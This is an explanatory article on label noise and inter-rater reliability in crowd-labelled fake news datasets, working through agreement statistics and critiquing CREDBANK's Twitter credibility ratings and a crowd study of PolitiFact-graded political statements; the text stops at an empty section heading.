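# Label noise and label reliability in crowd-sourced fake news datasets

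## How crowds label news and how reliability is measured

Fake news detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a claim, social media post or news article is true. Most programs for the task learn from examples. A developer collects such items, or groups of posts about one event, and gives each a label such as "true" or "false". The developer then trains a model, called a *detector*, to predict the label from the item's wording, the account behind it or the way it spread, and tests the detector on labelled items not used in training. Bad labels in the training data make the detector more likely to make mistakes, and bad labels in the test data can cause right answers to be counted as wrong, or wrong answers as right.

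Researchers place the most trust in expert labels, which are verdicts by professional fact-checkers, journalists or other specialists. The website Snopes publishes verdicts that range from "true" and "mostly true" to "mostly false" and "false", each with an article that explains the reasoning. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on fact-checking by crowds, describes how professionals trace sources, look for evidence and often revise their assessments together until they reach a consensus. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 88 papers, reports that there are few fact-checkers, that each label takes them a long time, and that they tend to cover only a small number of viral claims. New rumours therefore have no verdict at first, and most never get one.

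Crowds supply labels in four ways, two of which are paid rating and volunteer rating. Researchers can hire workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, or on the freelance site Upwork. Each worker judges items alone, and the researchers merge the answers, usually by majority vote. The CREDBANK dataset has thirty ratings for each Twitter event. Volunteers rate most visibly on Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users attach notes to posts that may mislead and review one another's notes, so they influence one another a good deal before any label exists.

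User reports, which people make by pressing a button to flag a post, are an even cheaper source of labels. But users may flag a post because they think it is false or because they dislike the person who posted it, and the absence of a flag is little evidence that the post is true. Users also post links to fact-check articles, often in reply to the post that the article refutes, and a researcher can use the article's verdict as the label for that post. The verdict comes from experts, but the crowd matches the article to the post, and the match can be wrong, for example when the article covers a similar claim from a different year.

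### Why a label may be doubtful

Label noise is the difference between a dataset's labels and the correct ones, where a correct one exists. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) traces it to insufficient information, mistakes (which experts also make), subjective categories and encoding errors. For crowd labels of news, it is more useful to distinguish carelessness, lack of knowledge, bias shared by raters and items with no determinable answer, because the remedies differ.

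Carelessness is the easiest source of label noise to deal with. Workers paid per item can click through without reading, which makes their errors more or less random. Researchers catch many of these workers with test questions, and can use statistical models to estimate each rater's accuracy even without an answer key. The remaining errors tend to cancel out when several people rate the same item.

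Lack of knowledge is a harder problem, since even a diligent rater may have no basis for a judgment. In *Understanding Information Credibility on Twitter*, Sikdar, Kang and colleagues (2013) describe survey raters as usually "unbiased but uninformed" because they know neither the sender nor the topic and mostly judge whether the text looks believable. Their experiment shows that such ratings can be of little use for single tweets. They ran two Mechanical Turk surveys on 4,000 tweets, half from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and half from the relief effort afterwards. In one, 381 participants saw the text, the sender's picture and the retweet count, and judged whether the message was credible, whether it was newsworthy and whether the sender was credible. In the other, 206 participants saw only the text and a definition of credibility, and answered a single question.

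The two sets of credibility labels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.04 for the storm tweets and 0.01 for the relief tweets, where 1 would mean perfect correspondence and 0 none. The surveys differed in both what raters saw and the question's wording, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the correlation. Sikdar and colleagues blame the lack of a specific definition, and report that the surveys correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 when they looked at credibility among newsworthy messages. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both measures they compared reuse the newsworthiness ratings from the first survey, which would make them correlate anyway.

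Raters can also share a cognitive bias, a systematic error that comes from the limits of human thinking but also saves people effort. Soprano's thesis discusses these biases at length. If a false statistic has circulated for years and most raters half remember it, they will tend to mark it true, even when each judges sincerely and independently. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that many raters make on the same item for the same reason. Asking more people of the same sort tends to add votes for the mistake.

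Some items cannot be judged true or false. "The economy is doing great" is too vague to check, a prediction about next year's election cannot be checked yet, and a claim that has lost its date and speaker may be true of one occasion and false of another. Strictly speaking, these items have no label noise, because they have no correct label for the recorded one to differ from. A dataset that allows only "true" and "false" will still record one of them, and audits of published datasets look for such claims.

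It is usually impossible to tell from the votes alone which of these causes is at work. A six-to-five split could come from bored workers, ignorant ones, two political camps, or a claim that nobody could settle. Some dataset builders therefore preserve the disagreement with a *soft label*, which stores the distribution of answers (55% true, 45% false) instead of the majority answer.

### Random, class-dependent and item-dependent noise

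How label errors are spread across items matters for any method that tries to correct them. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the standard definitions of these patterns in terms of the probability that an item x with correct label y carries the recorded label ỹ.

Under *random noise*, every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, regardless of the item's content. If there are K possible labels, each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1). For example, if a faulty script randomly replaces 10% of the verdicts on a six-point truth scale with a different one, a "mostly false" article has a 2% chance of receiving each of the five other labels.

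*Class-dependent noise* has a rate that depends only on the correct label, so the probability of the recorded label is P(ỹ | y). Raters who tend to believe stories would produce something like it. For example, they might label 30% of false stories as true but only 5% of true stories as false. A small table of these rates, called the transition matrix, describes the noise completely, and a researcher who knows the matrix can in principle undo the noise's average effect.

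*Item-dependent noise* has the general form P(ỹ | x, y), so the chance of a labeling error depends on the item's content as well as its true label. For example, perhaps 2% of raters would believe a false story that a pop star is a lizard, while 60% might believe an invented quotation from a real senator, written in a plausible tone and shown under a copied newspaper logo. A transition matrix would assign both items the same error rate because both are false, and that rate would be far off for each.

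(The vocabulary varies. Frénay and Kabán call the three kinds "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", and their middle term, confusingly, means noise that depends on the class.)

In 2014 Frénay and Kabán wrote that the literature had not made clear which kind of label noise is realistic, partly because few real datasets had identified errors. Islam and colleagues say that the two simpler models often fail in practice because difficult or ambiguous items attract more errors. Fake news gives another reason to agree with them, since people who fabricate stories often deliberately shape the features that readers use to judge a story. The labeling errors are then associated with features such as an official-looking layout, real names or a precise number, and a detector can learn this pattern.

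### Measuring agreement

Researchers can't count the wrong labels in a dataset without knowing the right ones, but they can easily measure whether raters agree. *Reliability* is how consistently raters would give the same labels again, correct or not. *Validity* is how well the labels capture what they are meant to capture, which for fake news is whether the item is true. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition of validity, because if raters disagree, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. But reliable labels can still be invalid, because two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

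The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is hard to interpret because some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who pick each label with equal probability will agree, on average, on half of the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, 95% of items belong to one category, so two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time, and an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

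An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement to expect by chance. To get Ae, one takes each label in turn, multiplies the share of items that rater A gave that label by the share that rater B gave it, and adds up the products. Kappa is then the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved: 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level, and below 0 for anything worse.

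Here are two imaginary raters who have each labelled the same 100 posts, nearly all of them true.

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: false | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Two raters agree on 92 of 100 posts, and each gives the more common label to 94 posts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If the same eight disagreements occurred in a balanced set, with 46 posts that both raters called true and 46 that both called false, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

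*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a project that labels disinformation narratives in claims about the climate, warns that chance-corrected agreement can be misleadingly low for rare labels. It therefore also reports positive agreement, which measures how far raters coincide on the items to which they gave a particular label. For its most frequent disinformation labels, positive agreement was 0.57 to 0.59. Artstein and Poesio, however, think the low chance-corrected values are deserved. Reliability implies an ability to tell categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters can reach high agreement without that ability.

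Their view seems the better one for fake news. In the table above, rater A called six posts false, and rater B agreed on two of them. Positive agreement for "false" is also a third, so the proposed remedy gives a similarly poor result here. If the dataset is meant to teach a detector what false posts look like, those six posts are the ones that matter, and the 92% is misleading because the raters mostly disagreed on them.

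Crowds usually have more than two raters, so Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to larger groups by counting pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters call a post true and one calls it false, one of the three pairs agrees, and the post scores 1/3. The average of these scores over all items is the observed agreement. To estimate chance agreement, Fleiss pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share of the total and adds the squares.

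Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

with Do the observed disagreement and De the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with two observers, Meg and Owen, who judge ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six. Of their twenty judgements fourteen are 0 and six are 1, and for yes-or-no data the formula reduces to 1 − (20 − 1) × 4 / (14 × 6), where the 4 is the number of items on which they differ. So an agreement of 60% comes out as an alpha of 0.095, hardly better than guessing.

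Alpha has become popular for crowd data mainly because it can handle missing ratings. On a crowdsourcing platform, one worker may rate five items and another five hundred, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for such incomplete and uneven data. Items with only one rating are left out, since there is nothing to compare that rating with. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that "true" against "mostly true" counts as a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false". The result depends on the type of scale chosen. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if the values 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if the distances between them are treated as equal. Alpha values are therefore hard to compare across studies that don't report which scale they used.

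When ratings are numbers, such as credibility from 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. The idea is to split the variation in the ratings in two. Some of it comes from real differences between items and the rest from the raters' errors, and the coefficient is the first part divided by the total:

r = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

If ratings vary as much within one post as across the whole collection, r is near zero. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of this coefficient with different assumptions and ask authors to say which one they used. The choice matters a great deal for crowds because some forms describe a single rater and others the average of a group, and the group figure can be far higher for the same data. *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation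 Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* adds that older guidelines did not cover designs in which different items have partly different raters, which is how nearly every crowdsourcing job works.

Researchers in computational linguistics mostly follow a convention from content analysis, in which agreement coefficients above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff himself later called 0.8 a fairly low standard. On a more lenient scale from medicine, anything above 0.6 is "substantial". Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of a threshold as "little more than a black art". The choice also depends heavily on how fine the distinctions between labels are. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) reports agreement of 0.887 on a two-way labelling of messages, 0.719 on broad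 narratives and 0.626 on specific ones.

The same paper reports nearly identical values for Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which can happen whether or not the labels are reliable. For plain categories, the formulas for Fleiss' kappa and alpha converge as the data grow, and Cohen's kappa is also close to them when raters use each label at similar rates. The paper is therefore wrong to treat the match as strong confirmation that its measurements are reliable.

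In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three raters audited 385 machine-written misinformation texts, partly to check whether each text kept the false fact it was supposed to contain. They were unanimous on about 56% of the texts, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.07, while the paper describes agreement as "fair" on Fleiss' kappa. Alpha and kappa should be nearly equal when every rater labels every text and the categories are unordered, so the two calculations probably treated the scale or the missing answers differently.

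None of these numbers measures validity, and neither does a detector's success in predicting the labels. Sikdar and colleagues found that their models predicted the survey labels hardly better than a constant guess. They then counted a tweet as credible only if raters had judged it credible and other users had retweeted it, and compared these tweets with those that failed both tests. Accuracy rose to between 92% and 95%. But their models could predict retweeting alone with 87% to 95% accuracy, so much of the gain may come from predicting retweets. They also concede that tweets that pass both tests may still contain misinformation.

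### Adding raters

If one rater is unreliable, the natural response is to average many. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a longer test, gives the effect:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and R_k that of the mean of k raters. The derivation assumes, as *How many days are needed?* does for readings from activity trackers, that each measurement is a true value plus an error, and that the errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging k ratings then leaves the item variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. Substituting the smaller error variance into the definition of r above and rearranging gives the formula.

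The gains are large at first. With a poor r of 0.2, ten raters reach a reliability of 0.71 and thirty reach 0.88. Real ratings can show a similar rise. In *Better Together*, people scored the quality of intelligence reports, and the reliability of the average rose from 0.498 with two raters to 0.897 with fifteen. The figure for two raters implies an r of about 0.33, from which the formula predicts 0.88 for fifteen. This match is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the pairs came from the same fifteen people. *A standard for test reliability in group research* points out that the added raters must also resemble the existing ones. The formula would not apply, for example, if ten nurses joined a panel of ten teenagers.

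An average rating can be highly reliable even when it measures only opinion. *Coding and Validation for Breadth and Desirability of 1,214 English Adjectives* applied the formula to a large group of raters and obtained a reliability of 0.99 for ratings of how desirable a trait each adjective names. Another group of similar people would therefore produce nearly the same ratings. A crowd's news ratings can be just as repeatable while reflecting which stories sound true rather than which are true.

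Majority voting on true-or-false labels needs a different calculation but leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that eleven raters each have a 60% chance of labelling an item correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right when at least six of them are right, and adding up the binomial probabilities for six through eleven gives about 75%. With 101 raters, it is about 98%. Most optimism about crowds rests on this calculation. But if each rater has only a 45% chance, a majority of eleven is right about 37% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

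Raters are independent if knowing that one mislabeled an item doesn't help predict whether another will mislabel it too. One way to lose independence is for raters to influence each other, as they do when they discuss an item or see earlier votes. Artstein and Poesio regard labels from such discussions as useless for measuring reproducibility, and He et al. note that evidence from other raters can help people or mislead them. Having raters work separately prevents this influence.

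Keeping raters apart does not prevent shared error, because the same items can mislead raters who have no contact. Suppose 70 of 100 items are straightforward and 30 are misleading. Each rater has a 75% chance of labeling a straightforward item correctly, but only a 25% chance on a misleading one. Average accuracy is 60%, and most raters are likely to get the misleading items wrong even if they never meet.

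| Number of raters | Majority correct: 60% on every item | Majority correct: 45% on every item | Majority correct: 60% on average, 30 misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 70% |

In the last column, adding raters makes the vote more certain to be right on the 70 straightforward items and wrong on the 30 misleading ones, so accuracy can never pass 70%. A researcher who knew only that raters average 60% accuracy would have expected 98% from 101 raters. The votes would not reveal the problem, because about three quarters of the raters agree with each other on both kinds of item. Only a comparison with labels from outside the crowd can distinguish them.

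## CREDBANK: thirty raters for each Twitter event

CREDBANK relies more on having many raters than most datasets do. Earlier rumour collections mostly began with stories that people already doubted, so they could not show how common such stories are. Mitra and Gilbert (2015) tried to avoid this problem by paying workers to rate, within hours, every event that surfaced in a sample of Twitter.

The CREDBANK collection ran for 96 days from October 2014 and alternated between software and people. It drew a little over a billion tweets from a continuous 1% sample of Twitter. From each block of a million tweets, software discarded any that were not in English or looked like spam, for example because the account was less than a day old. It then ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same tweets. Each block yielded fifty topics, and the three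 most probable words of each topic served as its name and as a search query. "Chelsea, game, goal" stood for a football match in which Chelsea had scored.

Most of the 46,850 topics were chatter. To find the events, ten Mechanical Turk workers checked each topic by opening a live Twitter search for tweets containing all three of its words. They decided whether the tweets concerned an event, defined as something that happened at a specific time and place and would interest people other than the author's friends. Workers who chose "event" also had to summarise it. A topic passed if at least six of the ten workers called it an event, and 1,049 topics (about 2%) did.

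Thirty workers then rated the accuracy of each event. They opened the same kind of live search, chose a point on a scale from −2 ("Certainly Inaccurate") through 0 ("Uncertain") to +2 ("Certainly Accurate"), and typed a reason. This produced 31,470 ratings from 1,736 raters, about eighteen each on average. Finally, software ran the three-word searches and stored matching tweets from up to seven days back. It collected about 60 million, or roughly 57,000 per event. (The public release later grew to 1,377 events, and some of the analyses below use that version.)

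To guard against carelessness, Mitra and Gilbert required workers to score at least 75% on a qualification test, which also trained them for the task. In a doctoral thesis on the project, *Understanding Social Media Credibility*, Mitra (2017) compared 34 ways of getting good work from crowds and found that screening and training people beforehand improved quality more than elaborate procedures did.

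One incentive is more questionable. In the event task, workers earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one. This discourages random clicking but also rewards guessing what everyone else will say. Mitra and Gilbert write that the accuracy task followed the same design principles, but they don't specify whether it included the bonus. If it did, raters had a financial reason to choose "Certainly Accurate" whenever they expected others to.

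### The pilot behind the number thirty

Mitra and Gilbert chose thirty raters based on a five-day pilot with 50 events. For each event they collected ratings from 40 workers and from three reference librarians at their university, who served as the experts. For every n from 1 to 40, they drew n of the worker ratings at random for each event, averaged them, and correlated these averages with the librarians' averages across the events. They repeated the draw 10,000 times for each n. The correlation rose with n and levelled off at about thirty.

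Their text gives no value for the plateau, but the graph's vertical axis is marked only from 0.3 to 0.6, so the curve probably tops out at around 0.6. At that correlation, the workers' averages would account for about 36% of the variation in the librarians' averages. Some of the shortfall may come from the librarians' side, since an average of three people is not very steady either. Still, Mitra, Wright and Gilbert (2016), in *Credibility and Dynamics of Collective Attention*, describe the labels as "expert-level human judgment", which is a strong claim to base on a correlation of about 0.6. A correlation also ignores any constant difference between the groups, so the curve would look the same if the workers had rated every event half a point higher than the librarians did.

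The levelling off means only that the workers' random errors have mostly cancelled out, so a thirty-first worker would add little. It happens whether the crowd's average settles close to the experts' or far from it, because adding workers doesn't remove the errors they share. The librarians also used a web page similar to the workers', so the pilot compares two groups of people reading tweets about unfolding events. It doesn't compare either group's ratings with what had actually happened.

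### What the intraclass correlation means for one rater

Mitra and Gilbert report an intraclass correlation of 0.77 for the full dataset and conclude that the ratings are highly reliable. This estimate equals the lower limit of their 95% confidence interval (0.77 to 0.81), which may be due to rounding or an error. They label the correlation "Average Random Raters", so it appears to describe the reliability of the average of thirty raters, not of a single rater.

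The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability r of a single rater:

0.77 = 30r / (1 + 29r)

0.77 + 22.33r = 30r

r = 0.77 / 7.67 ≈ 0.10

So only about a tenth of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between events, and the rest from differences among the people rating the same event. Using the upper limit of 0.81 instead would give an r of 0.12.

The 0.10 is an approximation. The calculation assumes that every event has thirty ratings, that the raters are interchangeable, and that their errors are unrelated, but none of this is quite true. A few events in the larger release have sixty ratings, and raters who saw the same misleading tweets probably made some of the same mistakes. The chosen form of the coefficient also assumes that the same raters judged every event, but each of the 1,736 raters judged only a small fraction of them.

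*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) provides a check on the formula's result. It reanalysed the 1,377 events after reducing the scale to "Certainly Accurate" against everything else. "Certainly Accurate" made up 79.7% of the ratings. The predicted chance that a rater would choose it was 81.4% if another rater of the same event had chosen it, and 73.1% if the other rater had not. When ratings have only two values, the difference between these chances equals the correlation between two raters of the same event, which is what r measures. The difference is 0.083, close to the 0.10 from the formula.

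A single rating is therefore a poor guide to how one event compares with another, partly because the events' average ratings hardly differ. Buntain and Golbeck (2017), in *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, calculated the mean rating of each event and found that the middle half of the events lay between 1.6 and 1.867. An event would score 1.867 if four of its thirty raters chose "Probably Accurate" and the rest chose "Certainly Accurate", and 1.6 if twelve chose "Probably Accurate" instead of four. Nobody could detect a difference that small from one rater's answer, however careful the rater. Thirty raters can detect it moderately well, since an r of 0.10 implies that the averages of two separate panels of thirty would correlate at about 0.77.

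### How many events were "not credible"

For 1,000 of the 1,049 events, a majority of raters chose "Certainly Accurate". No answer had a majority for the other 49, so no event had a majority for either of the "inaccurate" answers. Buntain and Golbeck write that one did, the rumoured death of a kicker on Baylor University's football team, but Mitra and Gilbert list it among the 49. The player had taken a very hard hit during a game, and many people on Twitter asked whether he had survived. "Certainly Inaccurate" was the most common rating for this event, followed by "Uncertain".

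Despite these favourable ratings, Mitra and Gilbert conclude that 23.46% of events were not perceived as credible. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that this share of the global tweet stream "is not credible". They counted an event as credible only if at least 70% of its raters chose "Certainly Accurate". Their results for other thresholds show how much the percentage depends on that choice.

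| Share of raters required to choose "Certainly Accurate" | Events that reached it | Events that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.32% | 4.68% |
| 60% | 89.79% | 10.21% |
| 70% | 76.54% | 23.46% |
| 80% | 55.29% | 44.71% |
| 90% | 20.30% | 79.70% |
| 100% | 2.38% | 97.62% |

By the same reasoning, a 90% threshold would make four fifths of events "not credible". The data give no reason to prefer 70% to other thresholds.

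The larger mistake is to treat a lack of certainty as disbelief. If twenty raters choose "Certainly Accurate" and ten choose "Probably Accurate", the event misses the 70% threshold even though all thirty think it happened as described. The 23.46% is 246 events, and in 197 of them most raters chose "Certainly Accurate". An event can also miss the threshold by chance. If three quarters of all such workers would call an event certainly accurate, a random panel of thirty still has about a 20% chance of including fewer than the 21 needed who would do so.

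The figure is also a share of events, not of tweets, and a story that stayed in the news could enter the dataset several times. In the 2016 paper, Mitra and colleagues removed the repeats for their analysis, which left 1,138 of the 1,377 events. They also divided events into four credibility classes, with "Low" for events that fewer than 60% of raters marked "Certainly Accurate". Only 109 of the 1,377 events, or 8%, were in that class. The original figure shows only that, for about a quarter of events, more than three in ten raters did not choose "Certainly Accurate".

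Getting "true" and "false" labels from CREDBANK requires a way around this lopsidedness. Buntain and Golbeck, who needed such labels to train a detector, considered majority votes uninformative and ranked the events by mean rating instead. They labelled events above 1.9 "accurate" and events below 1.467 "inaccurate", and dropped those in between, which left two classes of similar size, 203 and 185 events. Under this scheme, an event that thirteen raters call certainly accurate and seventeen call probably accurate has a mean of 1.43, so it enters the training data as inaccurate even though no rater thought it was inaccurate.

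### Perceived credibility and truth

Even with a better threshold, these ratings could not establish what happened. In the thesis, Mitra defines credibility as a "socially constructed" sense of accuracy, which people form from what others are posting. In Mitra's examples, a rater might choose "Uncertain" if the tweets conflict, and would probably choose "Probably Inaccurate" if most of them dispute the event. Raters who follow the instructions can therefore give a high rating to a false story that nobody has challenged yet. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that the process "cannot arrive at the truth of the event reporting".

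One event concerned schoolgirls whom an Islamist group had kidnapped in Nigeria. After reports of a truce, a rater chose "Probably Accurate" because the BBC was "cautiously optimistic" about the girls' release. That was a reasonable reading of the news that day, but the rating would stay the same in the dataset whether or not the girls were released.

Buntain and Golbeck compare CREDBANK with PHEME, a set of Twitter rumours that journalists labelled after a consensus about the facts had emerged. They argue that the journalists judged whether a story was true, while the crowd judged how believable it seemed. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two groups labelled different events. The crowd's written reasons also support their argument, since most appeal to impressions rather than outside checks (though at least one rater mentions doing "internet research"). CREDBANK has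 no later expert verdicts for its events, so its label noise is unknown.

### From one event to thousands of tweets

Detectors often classify single tweets, but CREDBANK has no ratings for those. The public release page, compsocial's *CREDBANK-data*, lists one file with the ratings for each three-word topic and another with the tweets that matched it. A developer who wants labelled tweets has to copy each event's label to every tweet in its group. The resulting tens of millions of labelled examples all depend on little more than a thousand collective judgments.

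Copying an event's label to its tweets also creates errors. A tweet announcing that the Baylor kicker is dead and a tweet explaining that he isn't both contain the words "Baylor", "kicker" and "dead", so the search collects both. If the developer marks the event as false, the correction is labelled false too. These errors are item-dependent noise, because they fall mainly on tweets that deny or question a rumour. Such tweets use distinctive words, which a detector could learn to treat as signs of falsehood.

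A true event can have the opposite problem. In February 2015 a white neighbour shot dead three Muslim students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The authorities suggested that a parking dispute was behind the killings, while many people on Twitter called them a hate crime. Of sixty ratings, 32 were "Certainly Accurate", which put the event in Mitra and colleagues' "Low" class. The killings had happened, so the raters' doubts were presumably about the motive. If the event's label were copied to its 35,282 tweets, a plain report of the deaths would be marked as no more credible than a guess about the motive.

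The raters could not have prevented this. They judged the event as a whole after looking at some search results, and none of them can have read more than a small fraction of the tweets that now carry their rating. Since the search was live, raters who opened it at different times may have seen different tweets.

### When the search results make no sense

Some workers chose the lowest rating, "Certainly Inaccurate", for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Mitra and Gilbert read the workers' explanations and found that some had chosen it because they could not see what the tweets had in common. One worker described the sources as credible but complained that the tweets were "not on any specific event". The topic "breaking, news, dead", for example, referred to an accident at a concert in South Korea that killed sixteen people, but those three words could match reports of almost any death. Most raters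 worked out which event it was, but a few were confused.

Mitra and Gilbert say there were only a few of these cases, but they could matter because low ratings of any kind are scarce. If about 80% of ratings are +2 and the overall mean is about 1.7, the two "inaccurate" answers can make up at most roughly 5% of all ratings. A developer looking for false events depends heavily on that 5%, and a handful of complaints about search results could be a noticeable part of it. The scale had no option for "these tweets are not about one event", which would have kept such complaints separate.

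### Keeping the whole distribution

Mitra and Gilbert suggest that looking for one correct label may be misguided. The ratings for some events spread across all five answers, and they ask whether researchers should model credibility as a distribution. With a soft label, the Chapel Hill event would keep its 53% "Certainly Accurate", 27% "Probably Accurate", 13% "Uncertain" and 7% for the two "inaccurate" answers combined, instead of being labelled only "low".

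This keeps information that an average loses. Thirty ratings of "Probably Accurate" have the same mean, 1, as fifteen of "Certainly Accurate" and fifteen of "Uncertain", but only the second pattern suggests that some raters had seen a reason for doubt that others had missed or dismissed. Mitra and Gilbert began to use such patterns by grouping the 49 events without a majority by how their ratings were distributed. One group, which included several Ebola stories and an argument between two basketball players that viewers had tried to lip-read, had many ratings of "Uncertain" and "Probably Accurate". The Baylor rumour formed a group of its own.

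Resnick and colleagues argue that if raters disagree because of legitimate differences in judgment, one should score a detector against each rater separately and average the scores, rather than score it against the majority answer. They treat CREDBANK's labels as subjective. That fits perceived credibility well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the kicker died.

A distribution from thirty people is also rather rough. If exactly half of all such workers would call an event certainly accurate, the share in a random panel of thirty could easily fall anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The share of raters who believe a rumour is not the probability that it is true. The ratings alone do not show whether a rater had seen conflicting reports or could make no sense of the search results. CREDBANK includes the raters' written reasons, which sometimes do show this, so a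 researcher could at least set aside ratings whose reasons were complaints about the search.

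## Crowd workers rating politicians' statements

Unlike CREDBANK's events, many political statements have already been judged by professional fact-checkers, so researchers can check a crowd's ratings against those verdicts. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, did this with 180 statements by politicians. They took 120 from PolitiFact, an American website that grades statements as "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" or "true". The other 60 came from RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian service whose verdicts they used in a simplified form ("negative", "in between" or "positive"). Each grade had twenty statements, split between the country's two main parties.

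About 600 American workers from Mechanical Turk took part. They saw each statement with its speaker and year, looked for evidence, gave a rating and supplied the URL of a web page that supported it. They had to search with an engine that Roitero and colleagues had built on Bing. The engine excluded the PolitiFact and ABC sites so that workers couldn't look up the answer.

Roitero and colleagues ran the task three times with different workers. One group chose from the three Australian grades, another chose from PolitiFact's six (with "lie" in place of "pants on fire"), and the last used a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers rated each statement on each scale, which produced 5,400 ratings.

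To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in one obviously true and one obviously false statement. Workers failed if they did not rate the false one lower, or if they spent less than two seconds on any statement. These are weak tests. Someone who clicks at random will rate the false statement lower a third of the time on the three-grade scale, 42% of the time on the six-grade scale, and nearly half the time with the slider.

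### Ten raters who hardly agree

Krippendorff's alpha among the workers was between 0.066 and 0.131, depending on the scale and the source of the statements, which is only slightly better than chance. If alpha roughly estimates a single rater's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.41 to 0.60 for the average of ten workers' ratings. The averages from a second panel of ten workers would then correlate with the first panel's at only about 0.4 to 0.6.

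The averages for the same statements on different scales correlated at about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Roitero and colleagues took this to mean that people judge a statement differently when the scale changes. But two panels of ten would agree about as poorly using the same scale, so the low correlations may have little to do with scales. Agreement with the experts was also similar on all three scales. One clear drawback of the slider was that 22% of the workers who started that version failed the checks, compared with 12% for the three-grade scale.

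Workers' average ratings tended to rise with the experts' grades, but the ratings for different grades overlapped a lot. For PolitiFact, the averages for neighbouring grades never differed significantly. Even "pants on fire" and "true", the two ends of the scale, differed significantly in only four of six tests. Workers rated "pants on fire" and "false" statements almost identically, perhaps unsurprisingly, since both grades mean that the statement is untrue. They distinguished the Australian statements better, with the "negative" and "positive" groups differing in every test.

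### Why the mean did best

The mean of the workers' ratings matched the experts better than the median or the mode (the most common answer, which a majority vote picks). The median is the textbook choice for such ratings because the six grades are in order but may not be equally far apart, and the mean assumes equal steps.

Roitero and colleagues give an example that helps explain this. Suppose four workers call a statement "pants on fire" and six call it "false", while another statement gets six votes for "false" and four for "true". The mode and median are "false" for both statements. If the grades run from 0 to 5, the means are 0.6 and 2.6. Only the mean reflects the four votes for "true".

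The mode is also weak when raters disagree this much, because with ten ratings spread over six grades, three matching ratings can be enough to decide it. Individual ratings leaned towards the "true" end, so a high grade could easily be the most common even for a false statement. The mode's worst mistakes were mostly false statements that it rated as true. Roitero and colleagues did not see the same tendency with the mean, which also counts the less common low ratings.

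### What merging the grades does

The crowd's ratings appeared to match the experts' much better after Roitero and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six grades into three pairs, or into two halves, counting "barely true" and everything below it as false. The average ratings of the two halves differed significantly on every scale.

Part of the improvement is real, because confusing "pants on fire" with "false" no longer counts as an error when there are only two labels. But merging also increases the size of each group from 20 statements to 60, which reduces the random error in a group's average by a factor of about 1.7. This makes the same difference easier to detect, even if workers are no better at telling true from false.

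A significant difference between two groups is also weak evidence that single statements can be classified reliably. Men are on average taller than women, but guessing people's sex from height alone would lead to many mistakes. Roitero and colleagues conclude that the crowd can separate true from false statements "with good accuracy", but they don't report an accuracy figure.

Merging the labels into two classes creates a problem for anyone training a detector, because "barely true" and "half true" are neighbours on the original scale but get opposite labels. Workers are least accurate on these intermediate statements.

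### Which workers did better

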